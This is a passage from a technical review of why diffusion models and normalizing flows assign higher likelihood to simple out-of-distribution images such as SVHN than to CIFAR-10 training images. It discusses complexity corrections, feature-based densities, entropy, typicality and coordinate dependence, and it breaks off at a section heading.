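Diffusion models show more directly where simple images gain likelihood, because the variational bound is a sum of denoising errors over noise levels. Goodier and Campbell argue that light noise is easier to predict on a simple image. In a noised image of a plain wall, almost any variation between neighbouring pixels must be noise, whereas in one of fur the network has to separate the noise from the fur's own texture.

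If a patch has Gaussian texture with standard deviation s and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 intensity levels, even the best possible denoiser leaves a fraction s²/(s² + 25) of the noise variance unexplained. This is 4% for a wall with s = 1 and 80% for fur with s = 10. When the noise rises to 100 levels, the fractions fall to 0.01% and 1%, so this texture contributes almost nothing to the difference between the images at that noise level.

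The Gaussian example with a fraction r of the training variance gives the same picture for a whole dataset. Let u be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of one coefficient in the training data. A denoiser that is perfect for the training data has an average squared error in the estimated noise of

(1 + ru) / (1 + u)²

Since r = 1 for in-distribution images, the error on outliers is smaller by (1 − r)u/(1 + u)². This difference is largest at u = 1, where the noise and the coefficient have equal variance. Half its integral over the log signal-to-noise ratio is ½(1 − r), the same lead per coefficient that outliers had in the earlier calculation. Four fifths of the lead comes from noise with a standard deviation between a third and three times that of the coefficient.

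Fine detail therefore affects the bound under light noise, while coarse layout affects it under heavy noise. If outliers differ from the training data only by having less detail, their error should be lower under light noise and about the same under heavy noise.

Goodier and Campbell plotted average denoising error against noise level for two pairs of datasets, training a model on each member of each pair:

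| Trained on | Outliers | Images with the higher average error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, at every noise level |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, by a wider margin |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | FashionMNIST under light noise, MNIST under heavier noise |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, by a wide margin |

The more complex dataset has the higher error in every row, except under heavier noise in the third row. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is smaller when the model has trained on CIFAR-10, as expected if training reduces the error on the model's own data, but the reduction is not large enough to bring CIFAR-10's error below SVHN's.

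The two models with inverted rankings behave differently under heavy noise. FashionMNIST and MNIST differ in coarse layout, since a shirt fills much of the frame and a digit is a thin stroke on black. Once noise hides the fabric's texture, the model trained on FashionMNIST makes larger errors on MNIST, as it should. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ranking stays inverted even when only the coarse layout is visible. SVHN's lack of fine detail would not explain this on its own. A likely reason is that house numbers also have simple layouts, often a digit or two on a plain background, so SVHN may vary less than CIFAR-10 at coarse scales as well as fine ones.

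The horizontal axis of these plots is the time step, and with a cosine schedule the first 9% of the steps covers all noise weaker than about 20 intensity levels. These low noise levels matter most for likelihood, and the bound weights them far more heavily than their share of the axis suggests. This is consistent with the probability-flow results on FashionMNIST and MNIST, where digits usually have higher likelihood than clothes even though their error is larger over part of the plot.

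The curves, which average absolute errors, conflict with the AUROC of 0.941 discussed earlier. However, Goodier and Campbell again state in a conference poster that CIFAR-10 has lower likelihood than SVHN under both models.

### High-density images under diffusion models

Experiments that change an image and recompute its likelihood give stronger evidence than average errors do. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test images from FFHQ-256, a set of 256-by-256-pixel portrait photographs, at six strengths and computed their likelihoods with a diffusion model trained on that set. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found that a CIFAR-10 diffusion model gave blurred images higher likelihoods, so the effect is not limited to large portraits.

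Karczewski and colleagues also compared likelihood with PNG size and found a correlation of magnitude 0.97, with smaller files having higher likelihood. This is the closest counterpart to the correlations Serrà and colleagues measured for Glow and PixelCNN++. But the calculation pooled the original photographs with their blurred versions, so 1,152 of the 1,344 images were blurred, some so heavily that little of the face remained. Blurring lowers file size and raises likelihood, which would produce a strong correlation even if file size and likelihood were only weakly correlated among the originals.

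Their search for high-density images, which produced the blank, cartoon-like and blurry pictures described earlier, included two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. One weighted all noise levels equally, as in the variational bound, and the other used weights chosen for sample quality. The table gives average bits per dimension for 1,024 images in each case, according to how far along the noising process the search started.

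| Images | Model trained with equal weights | Model trained for sample quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 4.44 | 4.23 |
| Search from 30% of the noising time | 2.65 | 2.74 |
| Search from 50% | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| Search from 70% | 0.24 | 0.46 |

In a separate test at several noise levels, none of 512 ordinary samples had higher likelihood than the corresponding image from the search. The two models give similar results, so the high density of plain images does not depend on one choice of training weights. Karczewski and colleagues attribute this high density to the images' low local intrinsic dimension, meaning that they can vary in only a few directions.

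Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, adapted a score network to output the log-density itself. They trained it to match two derivatives of the log-density, one with respect to the image and one with respect to the noise level. The first determines how density varies between images at one noise level, and the second links the levels, which makes it possible to normalize the density. The resulting log-probabilities varied greatly with image content but did not depend on which images were in the training set, which is evidence against memorization as the source of the differences. Models trained on different kinds of images, such as animals and house numbers, might still assign different log-probabilities to the same image.

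*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) scored synthetic image sets with a density model of greyscale ImageNet photographs. Sets that resembled noise had lower density than the photographs. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranked real ImageNet photographs with SiT, a generative transformer, using a score that combines each image's log-density with and without its class label. An exponent ω adjusts the combination. In the hammerhead shark photographs shown, the top-ranked images had relatively simple compositions when ω was low and more complex scenes when it was high. Both results are consistent with a link between simplicity and density, but the second rests on a few illustrative images, and neither study tested SVHN.

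The available figures allow only an indirect comparison between image complexity and the likelihoods of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. The AUROCs for PNG size alone and for the diffusion likelihoods that Kamkari and colleagues measured were, respectively, 0.077 and 0.064 against SVHN, 0.414 and 0.360 against CelebA, 0.483 and 0.528 against CIFAR-100, and 0.548 and 0.452 against Tiny ImageNet. Each pair differs by less than 0.1, even though the two groups prepared their images separately. The agreement for CelebA is weaker with the diffusion model that Heng and colleagues tested, which had an AUROC of 0.574.

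Two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank the images within each dataset differently. These groups have already computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so testing whether diffusion likelihood follows complexity from image to image would require only the PNG sizes of those images. The test would correlate likelihood with PNG size separately for each dataset.

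## Tests that subtract complexity or replace the pixels

If SVHN images get higher likelihood because they are simple, a score that removes the effect of simplicity should put CIFAR-10 ahead. Researchers have built several such scores from diffusion models, which separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN with AUROCs from 0.829 to 0.964. However, a score could reach these values just by favouring complex images, whether or not they resemble CIFAR-10. A stricter test computes the same score with a model trained on SVHN. CIFAR-10 images are then the outliers, so favouring complexity gives the wrong answer. A correction based on file size passes this test in one study but fails it in another, probably because of a mismatch in units.

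### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting the size of the compressed image from its negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the number of bits in the losslessly compressed file, and a high S marks an outlier. A smooth image has a low negative log-likelihood but also compresses to a small file, so the two effects at least partly cancel in S.

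The score also compares two models, because a compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits acts like a model that gives it probability 2^(−L(x)). S(x) is therefore the logarithm of 2^(−L(x))/p(x). The score is low when the trained model needs far fewer bits than the compressor, which suggests that the model has learned something specific about images of that kind.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies such a ratio, because it shows that the best way to tell outliers from in-distribution data is to rank images by the outlier density divided by the in-distribution density. Järve and colleagues show that if outliers are spread uniformly, the outlier density is constant and likelihood alone gives the best possible ranking. Among raw pixels, uniformly spread outliers are random noise, which looks nothing like house numbers and which Glow already gave far lower likelihood than photographs. Subtracting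 L(x) replaces the uniform density with the one implied by the compressor, which is higher for smooth images.

The correction can also be too large. Kamkari and colleagues multiply the file size L(x) by a weight λ, which is 1 in the original method. As an invented example, suppose a CIFAR-10 image compresses to 6.0 bits per dimension and an SVHN image to 4.5. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them negative log-likelihoods of 3.5 and 2.4, and a model trained on SVHN gives them 4.6 and 2.1. The table shows −log₂ p(x) − λL(x) per dimension, which should be higher for the outlier.

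| λ | CIFAR-10 model: CIFAR-10 image | CIFAR-10 model: SVHN image | SVHN model: SVHN image | SVHN model: CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −8.5 | −6.6 | −6.9 | −7.4 |

With no correction, the CIFAR-10 model ranks the images wrongly. With λ = 1, both models rank them correctly, and with λ = 2, the SVHN model ranks them wrongly. Any weight between 0.73 and 1.67 works for both. This range exists only because training changes the likelihood gap between the images, which is 1.1 under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.5 under the SVHN model. If the gap were the same under both, any weight that corrected one ranking would make the other wrong. A correction that works for both models is therefore evidence that the likelihood contains information about the training set that complexity had hidden.

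### Two studies with opposite results

Liu and colleagues applied the correction to probability-flow likelihoods, and Heng and colleagues applied it to the variational bound. Their results agree well for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, where the correction raised the AUROC from 0.180 to 0.870 for Liu's group and from 0.091 to 0.921 for Heng's. For models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, Liu's group found an AUROC of 0.973, almost the same as without the correction, while Heng's group found that the correction lowered it from 0.990 to 0.080.

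Adding the AUROCs for the two directions helps explain the clash. As before, the sum is 1 if a fixed property of the images determines the ranking, and 2 if each model always recognizes its own kind of data.

| Source | Datasets A and B | Trained on A, corrected | Trained on B, corrected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 1.843 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.792 | 0.976 | 1.768 |
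| Liu and colleagues | FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.912 | 1.000 | 1.912 |
| Liu and colleagues | KMNIST and MNIST | 0.951 | 0.903 | 1.854 |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.568 | 0.468 | 1.036 |
| Heng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.921 | 0.080 | 1.001 |
| Heng and colleagues | CelebA and SVHN | 0.972 | 0.028 | 1.000 |
| Heng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.516 | 0.485 | 1.001 |

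All three of Heng's sums equal 1 to within rounding, so the corrected score seems to rank images the same way whichever model supplies the likelihood. A ranking by file size alone would also be the same for every model. If the PNG score that Serrà and colleagues measured is reversed, so that small files count as outliers, its AUROCs for CIFAR-10 are 0.923 against SVHN and 0.517 against CIFAR-100, close to Heng's corrected values of 0.921 and 0.519.

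A mismatch in units would produce this pattern. Diffusion code usually reports likelihood in bits per dimension, while a file size is a total for the whole image. If the files of two 32 by 32 colour images differ by 100 bytes, the difference is 800 bits in total but only 0.26 bits per dimension. Subtracting the total from a likelihood that varies by a few units would be equivalent to setting λ to 3,072 instead of 1, and the likelihood would barely affect the result. Confusing bits with nats would change λ by a factor of only 1.44.

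Both groups took code for the correction from the same public repository. Liu and colleagues say they converted file sizes to bits per dimension, but Heng and colleagues don't state which units or compressor they used.

A different compressor is a less likely cause, because file sizes vary somewhat between lossless compressors, but not by a factor of thousands. In the invented example, the two files differ by 1.5 bits per dimension, and they would have to differ by more than 2.5 before the SVHN model failed at λ = 1.

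A reversed sign does not reconcile the studies either. Reversing Heng's whole score would turn 0.080 into 0.920, close to Liu's value, but it would also turn 0.921 into 0.079. If Heng's group had added the file size instead of subtracting it, SVHN would have moved further ahead under the CIFAR-10 model. The units are still an inference, but anyone with the original likelihoods could check them by converting the file sizes and repeating the comparison.

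If the inference is right, the 0.921 measures file sizes, not diffusion likelihoods. The case for the complexity explanation then depends on Liu's results, where the sum for CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose from 1.154 to 1.843. No fixed property of the images could produce that sum. Liu and colleagues chose PNG because it gave the best results of the compressors in the repository, which may have inflated the numbers a little. But choosing among a few compressors could hardly raise a sum from near 1 to 1.84.

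The correction helps much less in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images have similar complexity. It raised the AUROC from 0.520 to 0.568 for the CIFAR-10 model but lowered it from 0.495 to 0.468 for the CIFAR-100 model. Subtracting complexity therefore helps separate house numbers from photographs, but there is little sign that it helps separate photographs by class.

Results for a normalizing flow fall between those of the two diffusion studies. Kamkari and colleagues measured complexity by the smallest file that several compressors produced and tried a range of weights for the correction. The correction raised the flow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.835 but lowered it for the reversed pair from 0.987 to 0.771. With CelebA as the outlier set for the SVHN flow, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.639. The sum of the two AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN still rose from 1.050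 to 1.606, so the correction revealed information about the training data in the flow's likelihood too. Some weights that improved detection of simple outliers worsened detection of complex ones, as in the example with λ = 2.

### Subtracting part of the diffusion loss

Goodier and Campbell avoided a separate compressor by measuring complexity with the diffusion model itself. Since denoising errors under light noise are larger for detailed images, they used those errors as the correction. Let L_low be the average weighted error over the first k of T time steps, and L_all the average over all of them. Their score is

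R(x) = L_low(x) − L_all(x)

and a higher value indicates an in-distribution image. Only a fraction k/T of the 100 noise levels they tried per image falls below the threshold, so they ran the light-noise part T/k times to base both averages on equally many samples.

The subtraction is simpler than it looks. If L_high is the average error over the remaining steps, then L_all = (k/T)L_low + (1 − k/T)L_high, and so

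R(x) = (1 − k/T)(L_low(x) − L_high(x))

The factor in front is the same for every image. The score therefore calls an image familiar if its error is large under light noise compared with its error under heavier noise. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the choice of k hardly mattered:

| Share of time steps in L_low | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.964 | 0.985 |
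| 1/3 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 1/5 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 1/10 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| 1/20 | 0.947 | 1.000 |

On the colour pair, these values are only 0.006 to 0.023 higher than the disputed 0.941 for the whole loss. If 0.941 is correct as printed, the loss already ranked the two datasets correctly, and the new score had no inversion to correct. If its sign was reversed, as the loss curves suggest, then 0.941 comes from treating the image with the higher loss as the familiar one, and the new score would be only slightly better than a rule that favours images that are hard to denoise.

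In both pairs in the table, the outliers are simpler than the training data, so a score that simply favoured complex images would succeed on both. Kamkari and colleagues adapted the score to their diffusion model and tested it in both directions. The AUROC was 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.326 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. It was 0.781 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.224 for MNIST against FashionMNIST. The two AUROCs for a pair would sum to 1 if the score ignored the training data. The sums are 1.155 for the colour pair and 1.005 for the greyscale pair, compared with 1.060 and 1.236 for the uncorrected likelihoods. The score therefore contains a little more information about the training data than the likelihood does on the colour pair, but almost none on the greyscale pair.

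This is probably another overcorrection. Texture strongly affects the error under light noise but has almost no effect under heavy noise, as in the earlier example of a wall and a patch of fur. L_low therefore varies far more between images than L_high, and it can dominate the difference even though the formula weights both equally. A fairer test would use a weight for L_low that works in both directions, like λ in the file-size correction.

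The adapted version might also work less well than the original, so Goodier and Campbell's own model may not give 0.326. Running their original code on a model trained on SVHN would settle this.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

A more drastic way to remove the influence of fine pixel detail is to stop measuring pixels. Liu and colleagues did this in their inpainting detector, which uses a diffusion model but no likelihood. They hid half of each image behind a checkerboard mask, used a CIFAR-10 diffusion model to fill in the gaps, and measured the distance between the result and the original. They repeated this ten times per image and used the median distance as the outlier score.

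When the distance between an image and the diffusion model's filled-in version was measured as the mean squared error between pixels, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.155, slightly further below chance (0.5) than the likelihood's 0.180. The same diffusion model reached 0.992 with LPIPS, which compares images by the internal features of a trained network, and 0.970 with features from another network, SimCLRv2. The pixel error on SVHN stays small because a plain background is easy to fill in, even for a model that has never seen a house number. The features give more weight to mistakes in the digits, but they come from networks trained on large outside collections of photographs, so the comparison also uses knowledge that the diffusion model lacks.

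Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features instead of pixels. The features were activations from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model gave CIFAR-10 images higher probability-flow likelihoods than SVHN images, the reverse of the result on pixels.

Järve and colleagues did much the same with a variational diffusion model and features from ResNet-18 classifiers. The AUROC was 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.731 in the other direction. These sum to 1.600, while the sum for pixel likelihoods in Kamkari's experiments was 0.998. Features therefore distinguish two datasets that differ mainly in their classes, which neither pixel likelihood nor the file-size correction could do.

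The likelihood's two terms, the volume term and the Gaussian term, also contribute differently on features than on pixels. On pixels, Glow's volume term accounted for most of SVHN's lead. In the feature model trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian term alone separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.885, slightly better than the full likelihood.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from removing complexity. Part of it could come from the change of coordinates, since a density measures probability per unit of volume. Järve and colleagues show that a transformation can keep points in the same order but reverse which of two points has the higher density. For example, the density e^(−x) is 0.607 at x = 0.5 and 0.135 at x = 2. Changing the coordinate to y = −1/x neither adds nor removes information about the points, but the density becomes x²e^(−x), which is 0.152 at the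 first point and 0.541 at the second.

A classifier's features also contain information from labels, which a pixel model trained on CIFAR-10 never receives. Training the classifier pushes images of the same class together and can discard texture that does not help to separate the classes. The sum of 1.600 mixes the effects of the classifier and the diffusion model, because both differ between the two directions. Fitting the same density to features from an untrained ResNet-18 would show how much of the gain comes from reducing 3,072 pixel values to a shorter list of numbers.

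Further experiments by Ding and colleagues help separate the influence of labels from other factors. They fitted diffusion models to ImageNet features from several vision transformers and used four outlier sets, including iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| Encoder | Training data for the encoder | Labels | AUROC against iNaturalist | Average AUROC, four outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
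| MAE | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.414 | 0.638 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | No | 0.993 | 0.932 |
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 0.991 | 0.952 |

DINO shows that neither labels nor images from outside the training set are essential. The MAE and DINO encoders have the same architecture, feature length and training images, but differ in their training task. MAE learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches, whereas DINO learns to give different crops of one photograph similar features. With MAE's features, iNaturalist images tended to have higher likelihood than ImageNet images, so using features instead of pixels does not by itself prevent an inverted ranking.

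The diffusion model probably did not cause the MAE result, because a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training features had an AUROC of only 0.480 on the same task. MAE's features may keep more of the local detail that helps predict pixels, which would fit the complexity explanation, but Ding's group did not compare the likelihoods with image complexity.

Outside data can still matter a great deal. One test used microscope images of healthy tissue as the in-distribution data and images of tumours as the outliers. DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.613, while features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, gave 0.894.

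### Modelling the image and its label together

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (September 2025) keeps the pixels and adds a label. It mainly aims to predict when a scientific model will make large errors. The researchers train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y to learn their joint density. For a new input, they take the output y_pred from a separately trained predictor and compute log p(x, y_pred) with the probability-flow equation. They count a case as unfamiliar if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of a few training examples.

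In the image version, x is a picture and y_pred is a classifier's label. SVHN images generally had higher joint likelihood with their predicted labels than CIFAR-10 images did, and the rule flags only low values, so it would accept most of them. Their labels are all wrong, because SVHN images show digits and a CIFAR-10 classifier can only assign animal or vehicle labels.

SVHN no longer scored higher after the researchers perturbed the labels. The joint log-likelihood has two parts:

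log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Changing the label doesn't affect the first part, so the change in ranking must come entirely from the second part. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the diffusion model can rank the images themselves correctly.

The size of the effect may depend on how the label enters the model. Choosing among ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits, so an ordinary discrete label could not normally offset SVHN's lead under Glow, which was about 3,300 bits per image. But the probability-flow equation treats the image and the label as one continuous vector, and a continuous log-density has no lower limit. If a perturbation moves a label away from its training values, log p(y | x) can fall by thousands of bits even when the image is ordinary. Reporting log p(x) separately would show whether SVHN images still get higher likelihood without the label term.

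## Why high density need not mean high probability

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it gives house numbers higher likelihood than animals and vehicles. Image complexity alone does not explain how both can be true. They can because density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

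Several explanations start from this point but differ on whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also give SVHN higher likelihood. If it would, better diffusion models cannot remove the inversion. Otherwise, the inversion is an error in the models, and training them differently might correct it.

### Entropy and divergence

The entropy H of a distribution is the average negative log-density of its own samples. Let Q be the distribution of the outliers, with density q, and let p_θ be the model's density. The average negative log-likelihood of the outliers then splits into two parts:

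−E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −E_Q[log q(x)] + E_Q[log(q(x)/p_θ(x))] = H(Q) + D(Q‖p_θ)

The second part, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse the model describes the outliers than their true density would, and it is never negative. The same identity holds for the in-distribution data P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used it to derive the condition for outliers to have the higher average log-likelihood:

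H(Q) + D(Q‖p_θ) < H(P) + D(P‖p_θ)

For a perfect model the last term is zero, and the condition becomes D(Q‖P) < H(P) − H(Q). Even a perfect model therefore gives outliers a higher average log-likelihood than the data if the data's entropy exceeds theirs by more than their divergence from the data.

In the earlier Gaussian example, if the outliers have half the training variance in every coefficient, then per coefficient their entropy is 0.347 nats lower and their divergence is 0.097 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gap leaves 0.250 nats, or 768 nats over 3,072 coefficients, which is the same lead as before.

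The identity also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If a model fits the lower-entropy dataset perfectly, its average negative log-likelihood on that dataset equals the dataset's entropy. Its average on the outliers is at least their own entropy, which is higher, so the outliers must receive lower log-likelihoods on average. This fits the near-perfect results of models trained on SVHN, provided that SVHN does have the lower entropy.

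Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood than in-distribution images even if most of them don't score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an outlier scores higher. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random outlier and a random in-distribution image has mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ, the outlier scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². The bound is loose. For μ/σ = 1.52, it is only 57%, whereas Gaussian log-likelihoods would give 94%, in line with the diffusion model's AUROC of 0.064.

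Nobody has measured the entropies directly. A model's bits per dimension only gives an upper limit on a dataset's entropy. SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, the score of a Glow trained on it. Since the CIFAR-10 Glow scores 2.389 on SVHN, the divergence of SVHN from that model is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. So the CIFAR-10 model describes SVHN worse than a model trained on SVHN does, though its likelihood ranking doesn't show this. The entropy of CIFAR-10 also has an upper limit but no useful lower limit, so the size of the entropy gap is unknown.

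Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images but not to CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Glow rose with the noise and approached 1 once its standard deviation σ exceeded about 0.01. However, the identity implies the same result for any outliers, because noisy images have at least the entropy of the noise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that entropy is log₂(256σ√(2πe)) bits per dimension. At σ = 0.0105 it is 3.47 bits, already more than the earlier Glow's 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of SVHN's original lead comes from low entropy.

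Kim and Yoon also used this effect to build a detector. A separate pretrained network compares each image with the training set, and the detector adds more noise to less similar images before Glow scores them. The detector works about as well when Glow receives only the noise. In that version the likelihood reflects only the amount of noise, which the pretrained network determines, so the detector's success is weak evidence of what Glow has learned.

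Subtracting compressed file size, the correction discussed earlier, makes sense because it cancels the outliers' entropy. If r is the probability that a compressor implicitly gives an image, the average of log p_θ − log r over the outliers is D(Q‖r) − D(Q‖p_θ).

This argument does not depend on how a model computes its density, so it also applies to probability-flow likelihood. Training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 reduces D(P‖p_θ), but it cannot change the entropy of P or Q, and it does not directly optimize D(Q‖p_θ) because the training data contains no SVHN images. A diffusion model can therefore give SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, but the identity alone does not imply that it will.

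### Typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the puzzle by the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. A Gaussian with unit variance in each of 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away, close to √3072 ≈ 55.4. The density at the mean is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at that distance, yet samples essentially never fall near the mean because the region around it has so little volume. If the mean is a uniform grey image, that image has the highest density, but the model essentially never generates images close to it.

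The typical set is the region where the negative log-density is close to the entropy. An image x belongs to it if

|−log p_θ(x) − H(p_θ)| ≤ ε

for a chosen tolerance ε. A test based on this rule is two-sided, since it flags images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues apply it to batches of M images by averaging their negative log-likelihoods, which makes small differences easier to detect. They set ε by resampling batches from held-out training data so that about 1% of in-distribution batches fail.

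With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. When the training set was CelebA, the likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, and no tolerance could separate the two datasets.

Deciding about single images is harder. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary likelihood with a two-sided score, the distance from the median in-distribution log-likelihood, for models trained on CIFAR-10:

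| Model | SVHN, one-sided | SVHN, two-sided | CelebA, one-sided | CelebA, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Variational autoencoder, 64-dimensional code | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Variational autoencoder, 512-dimensional code | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Single multivariate Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The two-sided score removes the inversion on SVHN but does worse than plain likelihood on CelebA. A simple calculation shows why it must give something up. Let X and Y be the deviations of an in-distribution image and an outlier from the average in-distribution log-likelihood, and suppose both are Gaussian with equal spread. The outlier is farther from the average when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and have the same distribution. If a is the one-sided AUROC,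 the two-sided AUROC is therefore

a² + (1 − a)²

An AUROC of 0.064 would rise to 0.88, and one of 0.88 would fall to 0.79. Real log-likelihoods are not exactly Gaussian, and most measured values are somewhat lower than the formula predicts.

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* applied the two-sided test to single images, using the variational bound. Its cascaded diffusion models first model a coarse image and then add detail at successively finer scales. They split the image into scales by either a wavelet transform or a Laplacian pyramid, which stores the differences between blurred and sharper versions. The AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 were:

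| Diffusion model | SVHN | Single-colour images | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational diffusion model | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Cascade, Laplacian pyramid | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cascade, wavelets | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test detects noise because its likelihood is too low and flat colours because theirs is too high. SVHN's likelihoods lie between these extremes and overlap with CIFAR-10's, so even the best cascade misorders about a quarter of the pairs. The standard model's 0.53 is surprisingly low, since Heng and colleagues' one-sided AUROC of 0.091 for another diffusion model would give 0.83 under the formula. One possible reason is that the centre is too close to SVHN. If a model has partly memorized its training images, their average likelihood is higher than that of test images, and using that average as the centre moves it towards SVHN.

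The explanation also faces theoretical objections. Wang and colleagues note that samples are guaranteed to concentrate near one log-density only for special families of distributions, such as log-concave ones, and not for photographs in general. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the outliers. A low-entropy outlier set with a large divergence from the model can have the same average likelihood as the training set.

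Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question why typical sets should define familiarity. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. Typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads, so the sequence of 100 heads is not typical, yet it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with it gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. Small size and high total probability therefore aren't unique to the typical set. The typicality test is still useful in practice because it can catch high-density outliers that a one-sided threshold always accepts.

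A further difficulty is that diffusion models usually give their own samples lower likelihood than real test images, so real photographs are off-centre in the model's typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their test worked markedly better when they estimated the entropy from training images rather than samples. That version checks whether an image's likelihood is similar to that of the training data, which is not quite the same as checking whether the model would generate the image.

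### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be unreliable even if the model were perfect and the dimension low. Whether an object is an outlier should not depend on how one records it, so an ideal detector should give the same verdict after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density does not meet this requirement. If y = f(x), then

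p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

and the density falls wherever f spreads points apart.

Changing how brightness is encoded can change the relative densities of two images without changing the pictures or the information in them. Suppose each pixel's light intensity v is recorded on a scale from 0 to 1 and then converted to y = √v, which is similar to how cameras encode brightness. The derivative is 1/(2√v), so the conversion multiplies the density by 2√v for each pixel value. This factor is 1.6 at v = 0.64 and 0.8 at v = 0.16. An image with every value at 0.64 therefore gains one bit per dimension in log density over an image with every value at 0.16, which is almost as much as SVHN's lead under Glow.

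Le Lan and Dinh show that there is no limit to how much a change of coordinates can affect density. If the density is positive everywhere on a convex region, replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the previous ones gives a uniform density on a cube. Every image then has density 1, so likelihood cannot rank them, and every image also passes the typicality test. Other changes of coordinates can produce any ranking.

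The argument is somewhat weaker for digital images. Relabeling the 256 levels does not change the probability of an integer-valued image, and the inversion also occurs in models that assign such probabilities, including PixelCNN and diffusion models scored by the variational bound. But these probabilities still depend on the choice of levels, much as densities depend on the choice of coordinates. A camera that divided dark tones more finely would split one dark image into many, each with a smaller probability.

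The argument is compatible with Järve and colleagues' result that likelihood is the best possible score when outliers are uniformly distributed. A change of coordinates multiplies the in-distribution density p and the outlier density q by the same factor, so the optimal score, p/q, stays the same, but a uniform q does not stay uniform. Using likelihood in a particular coordinate system therefore assumes that outliers are uniform in that system. This does not guarantee that a diffusion model will give SVHN images lower likelihood, however well it fits CIFAR-10.

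Zhang and colleagues reply that the choice of coordinates matters only where the density is above zero. If an SVHN image has zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, it has zero density in every coordinate system, so no invertible change of coordinates can give it a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere, so the two groups disagree about whether SVHN images could be drawn from the distribution that produced CIFAR-10.

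### Misfit

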